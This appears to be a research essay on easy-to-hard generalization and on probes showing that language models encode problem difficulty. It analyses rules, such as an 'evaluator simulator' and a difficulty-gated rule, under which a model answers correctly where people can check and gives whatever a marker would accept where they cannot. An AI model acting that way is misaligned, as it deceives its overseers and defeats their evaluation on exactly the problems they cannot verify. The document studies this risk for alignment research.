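# Decodable problem difficulty and the cost of rules that treat hard problems differently

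## Two rules that agree on every easy label

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a machine-learning model performs on hard problems after its developers have trained it only on easy ones. Most research on it concerns language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train such a model on a vast body of writing, then on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with their correct answers. Almost anyone can supply the answers for school arithmetic. Answering questions in research mathematics is slow and expensive, the results contain mistakes, and some questions have answers that no available person can check.

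Easy labels are correct answers or judgements that people can supply reliably, and they exist only for easier problems. The label boundary is the level of difficulty above which people can no longer supply them. Above it, developers have to trust that the model has learned the rule "answer correctly" and will keep following it. But the rule "answer correctly when the problem is easy, and do something else when it is hard" fits the same labels.

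### Why trusted answers run out

People who hold or are studying for a doctorate can be wrong as much as 40% of the time on sufficiently specialised physics problems with objective answers, according to earlier work cited in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024). Careful vetting does not remove all errors either. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the collection, reports in its documentation, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12. Epoch AI does not specify the kinds of error, so the share of problems with a wrong answer may be much lower.

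The same problem occurs in physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to re-examine questions on which the official grading had marked every attempt by a strong model wrong. In three collections drawn from public sources such as exercises and examinations, the physicists traced 148 of 152 such cases to a defective question, a wrong reference answer or a faulty grader, and the other four to the model. One automatic grader had given no credit for a correct formula because the model had written it in a different but equivalent form. The physicists looked mainly at cases already marked wrong, so these numbers are not an error rate for the collections as a whole. They suggest that when a strong model and an answer key disagree about a hard problem, the key is often at fault, and a developer who trained on that key would teach the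 model the key's mistakes.

Training on easy problems alone is appealing because a language model has already absorbed a great deal of difficult material before fine-tuning, and a few examples may be enough to show it what sort of output people want. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy data brings out a model's existing knowledge and skills in a "hardness-invariant way", so training on third-grade science questions would also draw out its knowledge of college physics. Their experiments found strong transfer from easy to hard problems, although *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes the evidence as still in dispute. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the hope in terms of honesty. The hope is that there is some simple way to translate what a model represents about the world into plain language, and that training on questions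 people can answer reliably will find it.

### What fine-tuning changes and what a probe reads

A model's weights are the stored numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In fine-tuning, a program compares the model's answer to each training question with the label, computes a penalty called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Hase and colleagues also use "fine-tuning" to describe placing a handful of worked examples in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

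Activations are the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes a text. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. The text passes through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long, for every word or word fragment.

A linear probe multiplies each of those numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If $z$ is the list of activations and $w$ is the list of weights, the sum is $w^{T}z$. Researchers choose $w$ so that the sum predicts some property on labelled examples, without changing the model. Hase and colleagues used probes to answer multiple-choice questions. They fed the model the question with each possible answer in turn, read the activations at the last position, and picked the answer with the highest sum. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised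 Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would also separate correct from incorrect solutions to mathematical word problems.

We can use the same method to look for difficulty, by fitting $w$ so that the sum predicts how hard each problem is. The fitted $w$ marks a difficulty direction, a line through the space of possible activations along which the probe's predicted difficulty rises or falls. A successful probe establishes that the activations contain information about difficulty. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that deciding what to conclude from the presence of such information requires separate thought.

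### A contest with trusted answers below 0.4

Suppose every problem $x$ in a large archive of contest problems has a difficulty rating $d(x)$ between 0 and 1. (It matters a good deal whether the rating measures difficulty for a person or for the model.) Trusted answers exist only for problems rated below 0.4, so 0.4 is the label boundary. A developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 problems below this boundary.

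Write $c(x)$ for the correct answer to a problem and $m(x)$ for the answer that a typical marker would accept, right or wrong. The uniform rule, which the developer wants, gives $c(x)$ whatever the difficulty. A difficulty-conditioned rule with threshold $t$ gives

$$C_t(x) = \begin{cases} c(x) & \text{if } d(x) < t \\ m(x) & \text{if } d(x) \ge t. \end{cases}$$

The gate is the part that compares $d(x)$ with $t$ and selects one of the two behaviours. Suppose $t$ is 0.7. All 1,000 training problems have ratings below 0.4, so the gate selects $c(x)$ every time. The uniform rule also gives $c(x)$ every time, so the two rules have the same loss, however the developer computes it from answers and labels.

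The result is the same for any threshold above 0.4, not just 0.7. The two rules would still be tied after training on a million more problems from below the label boundary, and a test on easy problems held back from training would not separate them either. To tell them apart, the developer needs a problem rated 0.7 or higher on which a typical marker goes wrong, together with its correct answer, and the label boundary excludes such problems.

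*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about research tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If nobody can evaluate performance on a task, nobody can directly measure how well training on an easier substitute carries over to it. Contest problems are easier to evaluate because each has a definite answer that somebody may establish later.

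$C_t$ matches every training label even when its threshold is below 0.4, because above the threshold it gives the marker's answer, and on easy problems the marker is right. A rule that instead left hard problems blank would not match the labels at a threshold of 0.3, since it would leave every training problem between 0.3 and 0.4 blank. The threshold of $C_t$ can drop all the way to zero, where the rule becomes an evaluator simulator, which gives the answer the evaluator would believe, right or wrong, on every problem.

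In an invented example where the three rules give different results, a typical marker gets 20 wrong out of 100 problems rated 0.5, and 50 wrong out of another 100 rated 0.8.

| Rule | Correct on the 1,000 training problems | Correct on 100 problems rated 0.5 | Correct on 100 problems rated 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Difficulty-conditioned rule, threshold 0.7 | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
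| Evaluator simulator | 1,000 | 80 | 50 |

At difficulty 0.8, the difficulty-conditioned rule and the evaluator simulator give the same answers. They differ only between 0.4 and 0.7, on problems where the marker errs. On those problems, the evaluator simulator already gives wrong answers, while the difficulty-conditioned rule still appears to make no errors. A developer who could obtain trusted answers up to 0.6 would therefore detect the evaluator simulator's errors but still accept the difficulty-conditioned rule.

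The table assumes a model that could solve all of these problems, but a real model will fail some hard problems because they are beyond its ability. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* separates this kind of failure from a failure to report what the model knows. It looks at cases where a model demonstrably uses some knowledge for another purpose, such as predicting the next word of a French sentence, and checks whether the model also reports that knowledge when asked. The post also sorts questions into four groups: those that people answer quickly, those that take careful thought, those that careful people get wrong but a very thorough analysis gets right, and those that people never get right. Training can cover the first three. On this picture, a model has to make a few large jumps between unlike groups, which is less reassuring than small steps along a smooth scale,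 such as from 0.39 to 0.41.

### The diamond in the vault

The evaluator simulator comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and moving parts. One component, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. People judge the forecasts, and the system carries out plans whose forecasts look good to them. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some of those may end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a doctored camera, even though the footage looks fine. The predictor forecasts that footage correctly, so its computation must take the tampering into account.

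To get at this information, Christiano and colleagues attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about the vault. The developers do not know the right answers for the complicated plans, so they train the reporter on episodes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that honest answers carry over to the complicated plans. At least two reporters fit those episodes perfectly. A direct translator translates the predictor's internal information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator (the original name for the evaluator simulator) uses the actions and the footage to infer what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

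The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the contrast with two worlds that produce identical camera footage. In the first, the diamond is safe. In the second, a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

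The two reporters have the same loss when the labels are flawless, as in the contest, but the human simulator does better when the labels are flawed, because it reproduces the evaluators' mistakes and the direct translator does not. The error rates in hard answer keys therefore matter for a second reason. Predictable mistakes in the training labels reward the wrong rule, as well as making the right one harder to learn. Canavan and colleagues also worry that what people believe may be a more prominent feature inside a model than what is true.

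A difficulty-conditioned rule requires the model to represent how hard a problem is, because the rule behaves differently on hard problems. An evaluator simulator is wrong wherever the evaluator is wrong, and this would be true even in a model with no representation of difficulty. Evidence that a model represents difficulty is therefore relevant to the difficulty-conditioned rule but almost irrelevant to the evaluator simulator, even though both may give the same wrong answer to the same hard problem.

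Christiano and colleagues set gated rules aside early on. Their example is a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana", and they expected realistic regularization (techniques that discourage needlessly complicated solutions) to deal with it. That seems right for the year, because the condition is arbitrary and the model would have to learn it specially. It is less clear for difficulty. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* observes that a model that already predicts people for some other task can reuse that machinery to imitate their answers, whereas it may have to learn honest translation from scratch. A gate based on difficulty could likewise need less new machinery if the model already computes difficulty for another purpose.

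### Four separate claims

The worry about difficulty-conditioned rules therefore rests on four claims, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

Difficulty is decodable if a probe can predict a problem's rating from the model's activations. In the contest, this means that a weighted sum of the activations is close to the correct rating, 0.3 or 0.8, for unseen problems.

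A model uses difficulty if its later computation depends on it, so that changing the internal representation of difficulty changes what the model does. A probe may succeed on information that the model never uses. Using difficulty can also be harmless. For example, a model that writes longer workings for problems it represents as hard is using difficulty while still following the uniform rule.

A difficulty-conditioned rule is simple if specifying it takes few extra bits beyond the uniform rule, given what the model already represents. Those bits must cover both the gate that decides when to switch and the second behaviour to switch to. In the contest, that behaviour is the marker's answer, which takes few extra bits to specify only if the model already predicts markers.

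Training selects a rule that treats hard problems differently if fine-tuning on the 1,000 easy problems produces a model that follows it. Even when such a rule is easy to implement, fine-tuning may produce the uniform rule instead, which fits the same labels and doesn't need a gate to separate hard problems from easy ones.

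## Which kind of difficulty matters

The contest archive gave every problem a single difficulty rating $d(x)$, but researchers measure at least four quantities they call difficulty, and a problem can rank high on one and low on another. Which one a model represents matters a lot, because the gate in a difficulty-conditioned rule has to separate problems with trusted labels from problems without them.

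### Four quantities under one name

Human difficulty is how hard people find a problem, and researchers usually estimate it from how often people answer correctly. It depends on which people are tested, since a question that most school students miss may be routine for a mathematics lecturer.

Model difficulty is how often a particular model, under particular settings, fails a problem. A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. The decoding policy, $\pi$, covers the settings that affect this, such as the amount of randomness. For a question $q$ with correct answer $y^*$, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, define the expected success rate as

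$$s(\pi, q) = P(a = y^*),$$

where $a$ is the final answer from one attempt under $\pi$. They estimated it by running each question 50 times on smaller models and 5 times on a larger one. The number depends heavily on what counts as success. If a model solves a problem on 30% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will solve it at least once in five attempts 83% of the time.

Pooled difficulty combines the results of many models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* uses the public test results of more than 4,000 models on each collection of questions, and also sorts training questions into ten bins by this measure. A pooled score describes models in general and may not match the results of any one model.

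Difficulty of checking is how much work it takes to decide whether a proposed answer is right. It depends on the question, the proposed answer and what the checker has available.

### Item response theory

A raw success rate mixes up the problem with the people who attempted it. If 60% of contestants solve a problem at an international olympiad, it is probably much harder than one that 60% of an ordinary class can solve. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, separates the two by giving each person an ability $\theta$ and each problem a difficulty $b$. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

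$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

A student with ability 1 has an 88% chance of solving a problem of difficulty −1, where her ability exceeds the difficulty by 2. Her chance is 50% on a problem of difficulty 1 and 12% on one of difficulty 3. A student with ability 3 has a 50% chance on that last problem. A program estimates abilities and difficulties, which nobody observes directly, by searching for the values that best account for a large table of right and wrong answers.

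Multiple-choice questions need a correction for guessing. With five options, a student who guesses at random is still right 20% of the time, so the 12% above becomes about 30%.

The formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the result. Because the scale has no natural zero, difficulty scores from two separate groups of test-takers can be compared only if something links the groups, such as problems that both attempted.

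### How Easy2Hard-Bench rates its problems

Much of the research on whether models represent difficulty relies on ratings from *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which gives every problem in its six collections a numerical difficulty score. Two of the collections matter most here.

The AMC collection contains 3,975 problems from American school mathematics contests. The organisers publish the percentage of contestants who solved each problem, or scores from which Ding and colleagues could calculate it. To estimate difficulty, they fitted an item response model with a guessing term, assuming that contestants at a given level are equally able from year to year. They then rescaled the estimates to run from 0 to 1. A question about how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes has a difficulty of 0.134. A question about the largest number of distinct integers in a 16-by-16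 table, under a restriction on its rows and columns, has a difficulty of 0.784.

GSM8K is a collection of school-level word problems with no comparable student results. Ding and colleagues instead used records of which problems various language models had solved. They searched for a subset of the models whose average accuracy ranked the problems as closely as possible to the way people did. They report that the finished ratings agreed with the majority judgement of student volunteers on 94% of the pairs compared. Because they chose the models to match human rankings, this agreement is weak evidence that the same problems are hard for models and people. The GSM8K scores are best read as difficulty pooled across the chosen models and skewed towards human difficulty.

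The two collections also have separate scales. One GSM8K problem asks how many sheep live on a farm where the sheep and geese have 70 legs and 20 heads between them. It takes two lines of algebra but scores 0.756, almost as much as the 16-by-16 table. The collections also differ in their problems as well as their solvers, which affects comparisons between them. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) made such a comparison and found the AMC ratings easier to recover from activations than the GSM8K ones. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring both human and model difficulty on the same AMC problems.

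### Signals that stand in for difficulty

Records of thousands of attempts are rare, so researchers often use a stand-in for difficulty, such as sentence length. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) sorts difficulty signals by whether they come from people or a model and whether they depend on the task.

| | Independent of the task | Dependent on the task |
|---|---|---|
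| From people | Sentence length, word rarity, readability | Disagreement between the people who label an example |
| From a model | How unexpected the model finds the text | The model's confidence and loss on an example during training |

They compared the signals on a collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. All the task-independent signals together explained less than 5% of the variation in human disagreement and less than 10% in any of the training signals. Human disagreement did correlate with the models' confidence and loss. The result comes from one collection and three small, older models, so it may not apply to mathematics. Still, it suggests that a gate based on long sentences or rare words, though easy to build, would be poor at finding the examples that people cannot label reliably.

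### Four cases where the measures differ

| Case | For people to solve | For a strong model to solve | For people to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting 400 identical symbols | Easy but tedious | Hard | Easy |
| A problem from an advanced school contest | Hard for most students | Easy | Easy with the official answer |
| A formal proof of a deep theorem | Very hard | Often hard | Easy with a proof checker |
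| A factual essay on an obscure subject | Fairly easy | Easy | Slow and hard |

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many items each string contained. Each model counted almost perfectly up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317. A person with a pencil can count past these limits. For one model, replacing the commas between items with another symbol cut the limit from 89 to 19, though the change would make little difference to a person. Whoever generates a string knows its length, so the supply of trusted labels is unlimited.

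A problem that takes more work is not necessarily harder for a model. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) tested models on counting objects in short videos. Some models did well at a few particular numbers but failed almost completely at the numbers next to them.

Contest problems show the opposite pattern. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination is for students who have already done well in the AMC contests. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, solved 28 of the 30 problems from 2025 when it reasoned at length and gave its most common answer from five attempts. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in professional and school examinations. Of the third of US medical licensing questions that students found hardest, 70% were solved by more than 90% of the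 21 models tested. For SAT mathematics the figure was 32%. In every examination, at most 1.3% of questions were easy for students but too hard for most models. Failures like the ones in counting are probably rare there because examiners have little reason to set questions that nearly everyone can answer.

Human and model difficulty are still related. Li and colleagues report rank correlations between 0.13 and 0.39, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These figures partly reflect how well the models did, since problems that almost every model solves can barely be ranked by difficulty. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.24 to 0.30 between reasoning models' and people's results on deliberately obscured code. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares models with children, found that largely the same kinds of task were hard for both, but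 the difficulty of individual questions within a task matched much less closely.

A proof may take years to find, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a program such as Lean can check every step. *LLM verification* (2025) notes that mathematicians already check model-written proofs this way. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. For some other problems, checking an answer takes about as much work as finding it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers.

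According to the same essay, checking every claim in a piece of writing can take longer than writing it. A factual essay also shows a limit of the other three measures. The expected success rate requires a correct answer $y^*$, and so do the tables of right and wrong answers behind item response theory. Researchers can therefore calculate these ratings only for problems that somebody can already mark. A model's internal representation of difficulty may or may not extend sensibly beyond those problems.

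### Which measure follows the label boundary

Let $f(x)$ be the feature that the gate reads, and $t$ its threshold. The rule is sure to fit the training labels if $f(x) < t$ for every training problem. It matters only if some problems the model is given later have $f(x) \ge t$.

Model difficulty does badly on both conditions. A training set may include counting problems that the model usually fails even though their labels are reliable, so the threshold would have to be set above their difficulty. A strong model may also find many problems easy that no available person can mark, and the gate would not apply to those. More basically, model difficulty is less of a worry because a difficulty-conditioned rule does the most damage on problems the model could have answered correctly, and model difficulty is low on those by definition. A gate based on it would mostly change answers that were going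 to be wrong anyway.

Predicting when a model is likely to fail can be useful, because the model can then decline to answer or a developer can send the question elsewhere. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted each model's chance of success from its activations and weighed it against the price of running that model. On one mathematics collection, choosing models this way matched the accuracy of their best model at about 70% lower cost. A rule based on model difficulty could still do harm if it triggered a confident bluff when the model should have said that it did not know.

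Pooled difficulty shares these weaknesses, and it also averages over models other than the one in training.

Human difficulty fits the boundary better, and the Rasch formula shows why. Suppose a developer trusts a label only if the person who supplies it has at least a 95% chance of being right. The formula then requires

$$\theta - b \ge \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94.$$

A labeller with ability 4 can supply trusted answers up to a difficulty of about 1.06, so the label boundary is a point on the scale of human difficulty. If the developer hires someone with ability 5, the boundary moves up to 2.06 and the problems stay in the same order. This works only if one scale describes everybody. A physicist and a number theorist will disagree about which problems are hard, so a developer who employs both can't describe the boundary as a single point on one scale.

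Difficulty of checking is the better measure when people grade answers the model has produced. The developer's staff may be unable to find a certain proof themselves, but they can label it if the model writes it in Lean. Few people can mark an essay reliably, though anyone can write one. If the training method instead has people write the correct answers themselves, the boundary depends on how hard the problems are for them to solve.

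A sceptic can object that money and expertise set the boundary between labelled and unlabelled problems, so no single feature of a problem needs to match it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* points out that preparation can make checking much easier. Anyone can mark a contest problem with an answer key, or check a program with good test cases. When an expert writes a key, an unlabelled problem becomes labelled, but its text stays the same. The model computes the same activations as before, so nothing it computes from the text can follow the boundary exactly.

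This is correct, but the gate only has to switch somewhere above the boundary, as the rule with a threshold of 0.7 did in the contest. Spending more on labels exposes the rule only once the boundary passes that threshold. Until then, unlabelled problems between the boundary and the threshold get correct answers, so the rule is not penalized in training.

The objection is stronger when trusted labels are spread across the whole range. Suppose the developer adds 20 expert-checked problems, all rated 0.9, that a typical marker gets wrong. Every rule $C_t$ with a threshold of 0.9 or below now contradicts those labels. A gate could still avoid contradicting them by switching above 0.9, where fewer problems remain, or by using another feature that distinguishes the 20 problems, such as their subject.

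## What probes find about difficulty in language models

A gate can switch only on something the model can compute from a problem's text. Several research groups have fitted linear probes and found that models can compute difficulty this way. Human difficulty fits the label boundary better than model difficulty does, and it is also easier to recover. But a program that only counts the words in a question also recovers a good part of human difficulty.

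### From a problem to a predicted rating

A probing experiment starts with problems that already have difficulty ratings. The researcher puts each problem in the model's chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message in a chat model's input. The template adds a few tokens (words or word fragments) after the problem, such as a marker for the start of the model's turn. The model processes this prompt once, without generating a reply.

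Researchers read the activations at the last few positions of the prompt because, in these models, the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point. Activations from the middle of a question therefore reflect only part of it. For the small model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the last position gives 29 lists of 2,048 numbers for each question, running from the model's input to its final layer. Researchers usually fit a separate probe for each layer and position, then look for the best one.

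To fit a probe, most of these studies use ridge regression. If problem $i$ has rating $y_i$ and activations $z_i$, ridge regression finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w^{T}z_i)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The first term adds up the squared errors. The second penalises large weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of that penalty. Without it, 2,048 adjustable weights could match the ratings of 400 problems exactly, even if the ratings were shuffled at random. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried eight values of $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 10,000 and kept the one that worked best on problems they had set aside.

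A probe has to predict ratings for problems it was not fitted on. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides 500 problems into five groups of 100, fits the probe on four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has served as the test once. The score is usually Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the true ratings. For $n$ problems without ties,

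$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $r_i$ is the difference between problem $i$'s two ranks. If a probe puts five problems in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, then four of them are one place off and $\rho$ is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. When ratings and predictions follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.88 means that the probe picks out the harder of two random problems about 85% of the time. At 0.73 it succeeds about 77% of the time, and at 0.15 about 55%. The measure ignores the size of the predictions, which suits our purpose, because a gate needs only an order and a threshold.

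### Sixty models and three collections

Lugoloobi and Russell probed 60 openly available models with between half a billion and 72 billion weights. They used 500 problems from each of three *Easy2Hard-Bench* collections: AMC, GSM8K and Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems whose ratings also come from human contestants. The best correlations were 0.88 on AMC, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K. The AMC correlation varied little, from 0.82 to 0.88 across the models they tested on it.

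These figures are slightly too high. Lugoloobi and Russell averaged each probe's correlation over the five folds and reported the highest average for each model, so they chose the layer and position on the same folds that supply the score. The best of several hundred probes will owe something to luck. With 500 problems, though, chance moves a correlation near 0.85 by only about 0.01, and one near 0.58 by about 0.03, so the inflation is probably small. The follow-up study by Lugoloobi and colleagues supports this. They chose the layer and position on 160 validation problems and then tested the chosen probe once on 2,975 others. Two mathematics models from the Qwen2.5 family scored 0.85 and 0.87, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for models of the same family and sizes in the earlier study. (The follow-up also had more problems to fit on, 640 instead of 400.)

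Larger models did a little better. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted the gap between each model's score and a perfect 1 to the formula

$$1 - \rho = C N^{-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $C$ is a constant and $\alpha$ now stands for the strength of the trend. On AMC, $\alpha$ was 0.045, so a model ten times larger has a gap about 10% smaller. The reduction is about 14% on Codeforces and less than 5% on GSM8K. The trend is also loose. Size accounts for 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the gap on AMC, and 12% on GSM8K. Models with only half a billion parameters already score 0.82 to 0.84 on AMC, so a model can carry a good ranking of contest problems long before it can solve most of them.

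Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode human difficulty better than difficulty for other models, but the two kinds of ratings cover different problems. The GSM8K problems are probably closer together in difficulty and therefore harder to rank, whoever rates them. Human ratings are not always easy to recover either. Scores on Codeforces range from 0.52 to 0.81, and the lowest are below the best scores on GSM8K.

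### Both kinds of difficulty on the same problems

The follow-up study avoids this confusion by using the same AMC problems for both kinds of difficulty. It includes GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning-effort settings, which control how much working the model writes before it answers. The table gives the Spearman correlations, along with those for two simple baselines that don't use a model's internals.

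| | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human difficulty:** linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Word counts | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Question length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Model difficulty:** linear probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Word counts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
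| Question length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Human difficulty is easier to recover in every column. A small neural network recovered human difficulty no better than the linear probe did, so a weighted sum of the activations seems to capture most of what they contain about it.

The fall from 0.58 to 0.40 is harder to interpret. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning makes a model's success harder to predict from its activations before it starts reasoning. I think part of the fall is due to how it was measured.

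GPT-OSS-20B attempted each problem only five times, so its estimated success rate can take just six values. At high effort, its most common answer was right on 84% of the AMC problems, up from 60% at low effort. Many problems then tie at or near the highest success rate, and no probe can put tied problems in the right order.

AUROC is less affected by this. It is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen solved problem than to a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would give 0.5. On AMC, AUROC fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort. On MATH, another collection of contest-style problems, it stayed at about 0.85. The study's main figure, an average over three collections, fell from 0.78 to 0.64, but about four fifths of that fall comes from 30 problems in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. At high effort the model failed only two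 of them, far too few to measure how well a probe predicts failure.

As effort rises, the correlation between the probe's predictions of model difficulty and the human ratings drops from about 0.65 to about 0.45, while the probe for human difficulty performs almost as well as before. At high effort, GPT-OSS-20B solves most of the contest problems and still encodes a clear ranking of how hard students find them. A difficulty-conditioned rule can be harmful only if both are true.

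### How much the wording gives away

The word-count baseline in the table, TF-IDF, gives each word in a question a higher score if few other questions contain it. A ridge regression then predicts difficulty from these scores. The baseline has no information about word order or meaning, yet it reaches 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty. Vocabulary is a good clue to difficulty in a school contest. A question about frosting cupcakes, for example, is likely to be easier than one about distinct integers in a table. Length is nearly useless by comparison, much as Toborek and colleagues found for sentence pairs.

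Judging by the squared correlations, word counts account for a little over half of the variation in rank, and the probes for roughly 70%. So the activations contain more information about human difficulty than the word counts do, but most of what a probe recovers is also available from the vocabulary.

In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on DeepMath, a collection of competition-level problems with difficulty levels that they describe as human annotations. The probes' predictions had correlations of 0.82 to 0.87 with those levels on three models. After controlling for prompt length, topic and the model's uncertainty about the first word of its reply, the correlation fell to 0.10 for a Qwen model, 0.29 for a Llama model and 0.43 for a DeepSeek model trained to reason at length. Length by itself had almost no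 correlation with difficulty for the Qwen model, so topic and uncertainty must account for most of the fall in that model.

These corrections can remove too much. If topology problems really are harder than arithmetic problems, a probe that detects the topic has learned something true about difficulty. A gate based on topic would work the same way, but it would switch by subject and so treat an easy topology problem as hard.

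Similar doubts apply to probes that predict a model's success. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a probe to predict whether a 4-billion-parameter model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.88. The AUROC was still 0.84 after he removed everything in the activations that varied in proportion to prompt length. Length alone gave 0.66. This rules out length as the main explanation, but length was the only baseline he tested, and a word count might have done better.

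*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) used a probe to predict a model's success on logic puzzles from its activations during the first 48 tokens of reasoning. The model runs the same layers several times on every token. On one set of puzzles, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76, while the model's confidence in its own words gave 0.52, close to guessing. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, the same confidence measure combined with a few facts about each question did about as well as the activations.

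Kirin also compared pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. The question's difficulty cannot distinguish the two answers, yet the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. There were only 73 pairs, and a second language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well. Success probes therefore seem to pick up both the difficulty of the question and how a particular attempt is going, and much of this is visible in the text.

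The success of word counts in predicting difficulty weakens the claim that models have a dedicated internal representation of difficulty, since a probe could score well by picking up vocabulary and topic. But it also makes the gate for a difficulty-conditioned rule easier to build. A model has to represent the words of a question anyway, and a weighted sum of those representations could serve as a rough gate even if the model didn't compute difficulty itself.

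Suppose that difficulty and the gate's input both follow bell curves, and that a developer trains on 1,000 problems from the easiest 40% of an archive. To fit every label, whatever the second behaviour is, the gate must stay off for all 1,000 problems, so its threshold must lie above the highest input that any of them produces. If the gate's input correlates at 0.85 with human difficulty, as the probes do, the lowest such threshold would typically leave about 13% of the whole archive above it. At 0.73, the correlation for word counts, the figure is about 5%. A gate based on wording would miss most of the hard problems, but it would still switch on for about one problem in twenty, almost all of them from outside the difficulty range of the training set.

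### Translated problems

One way to separate difficulty from vocabulary is to translate the problems. For *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to translate the AMC problems from English into 20 other languages.

Probes were fitted on about 3,000 problems in one language and tested on about 1,000 different problems in the same language or another one. Across four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the average correlation was 0.80 to 0.85 within a language and 0.76 to 0.78 between languages.

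A count of English words would be of little use on a problem in Swahili, so the probes must rely on something that the languages share inside the model. This could be difficulty itself, but it could also be the problem's numbers, formulas or topic, which translation leaves unchanged.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which has 32 layers, probes did best around layer 30 when tested in the language they were trained on, and around layer 16 when tested in another language. Using the deeper layer lowered the cross-language correlation by 0.18, while using the earlier layer lowered the same-language correlation by only 0.01. Civelli and colleagues infer that the model first forms an estimate of difficulty that is common to all languages and then makes it specific to one. They chose the layer and the ridge penalty on the test problems, which inflates all the scores a little but is unlikely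 to have produced a gap of 0.18.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) used probes to identify a question's level in Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts educational tasks by the kind of thinking they require, from recalling a fact to creating something new. The probes were right about 90% of the time, well above classifiers that used word counts or a numerical summary of the text. Cognitive level differs from difficulty, since recalling an obscure date can be harder than a simple act of analysis, but the result suggests that activations can hold more information about a task's demands than its vocabulary does.

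### From easier problems to harder ones

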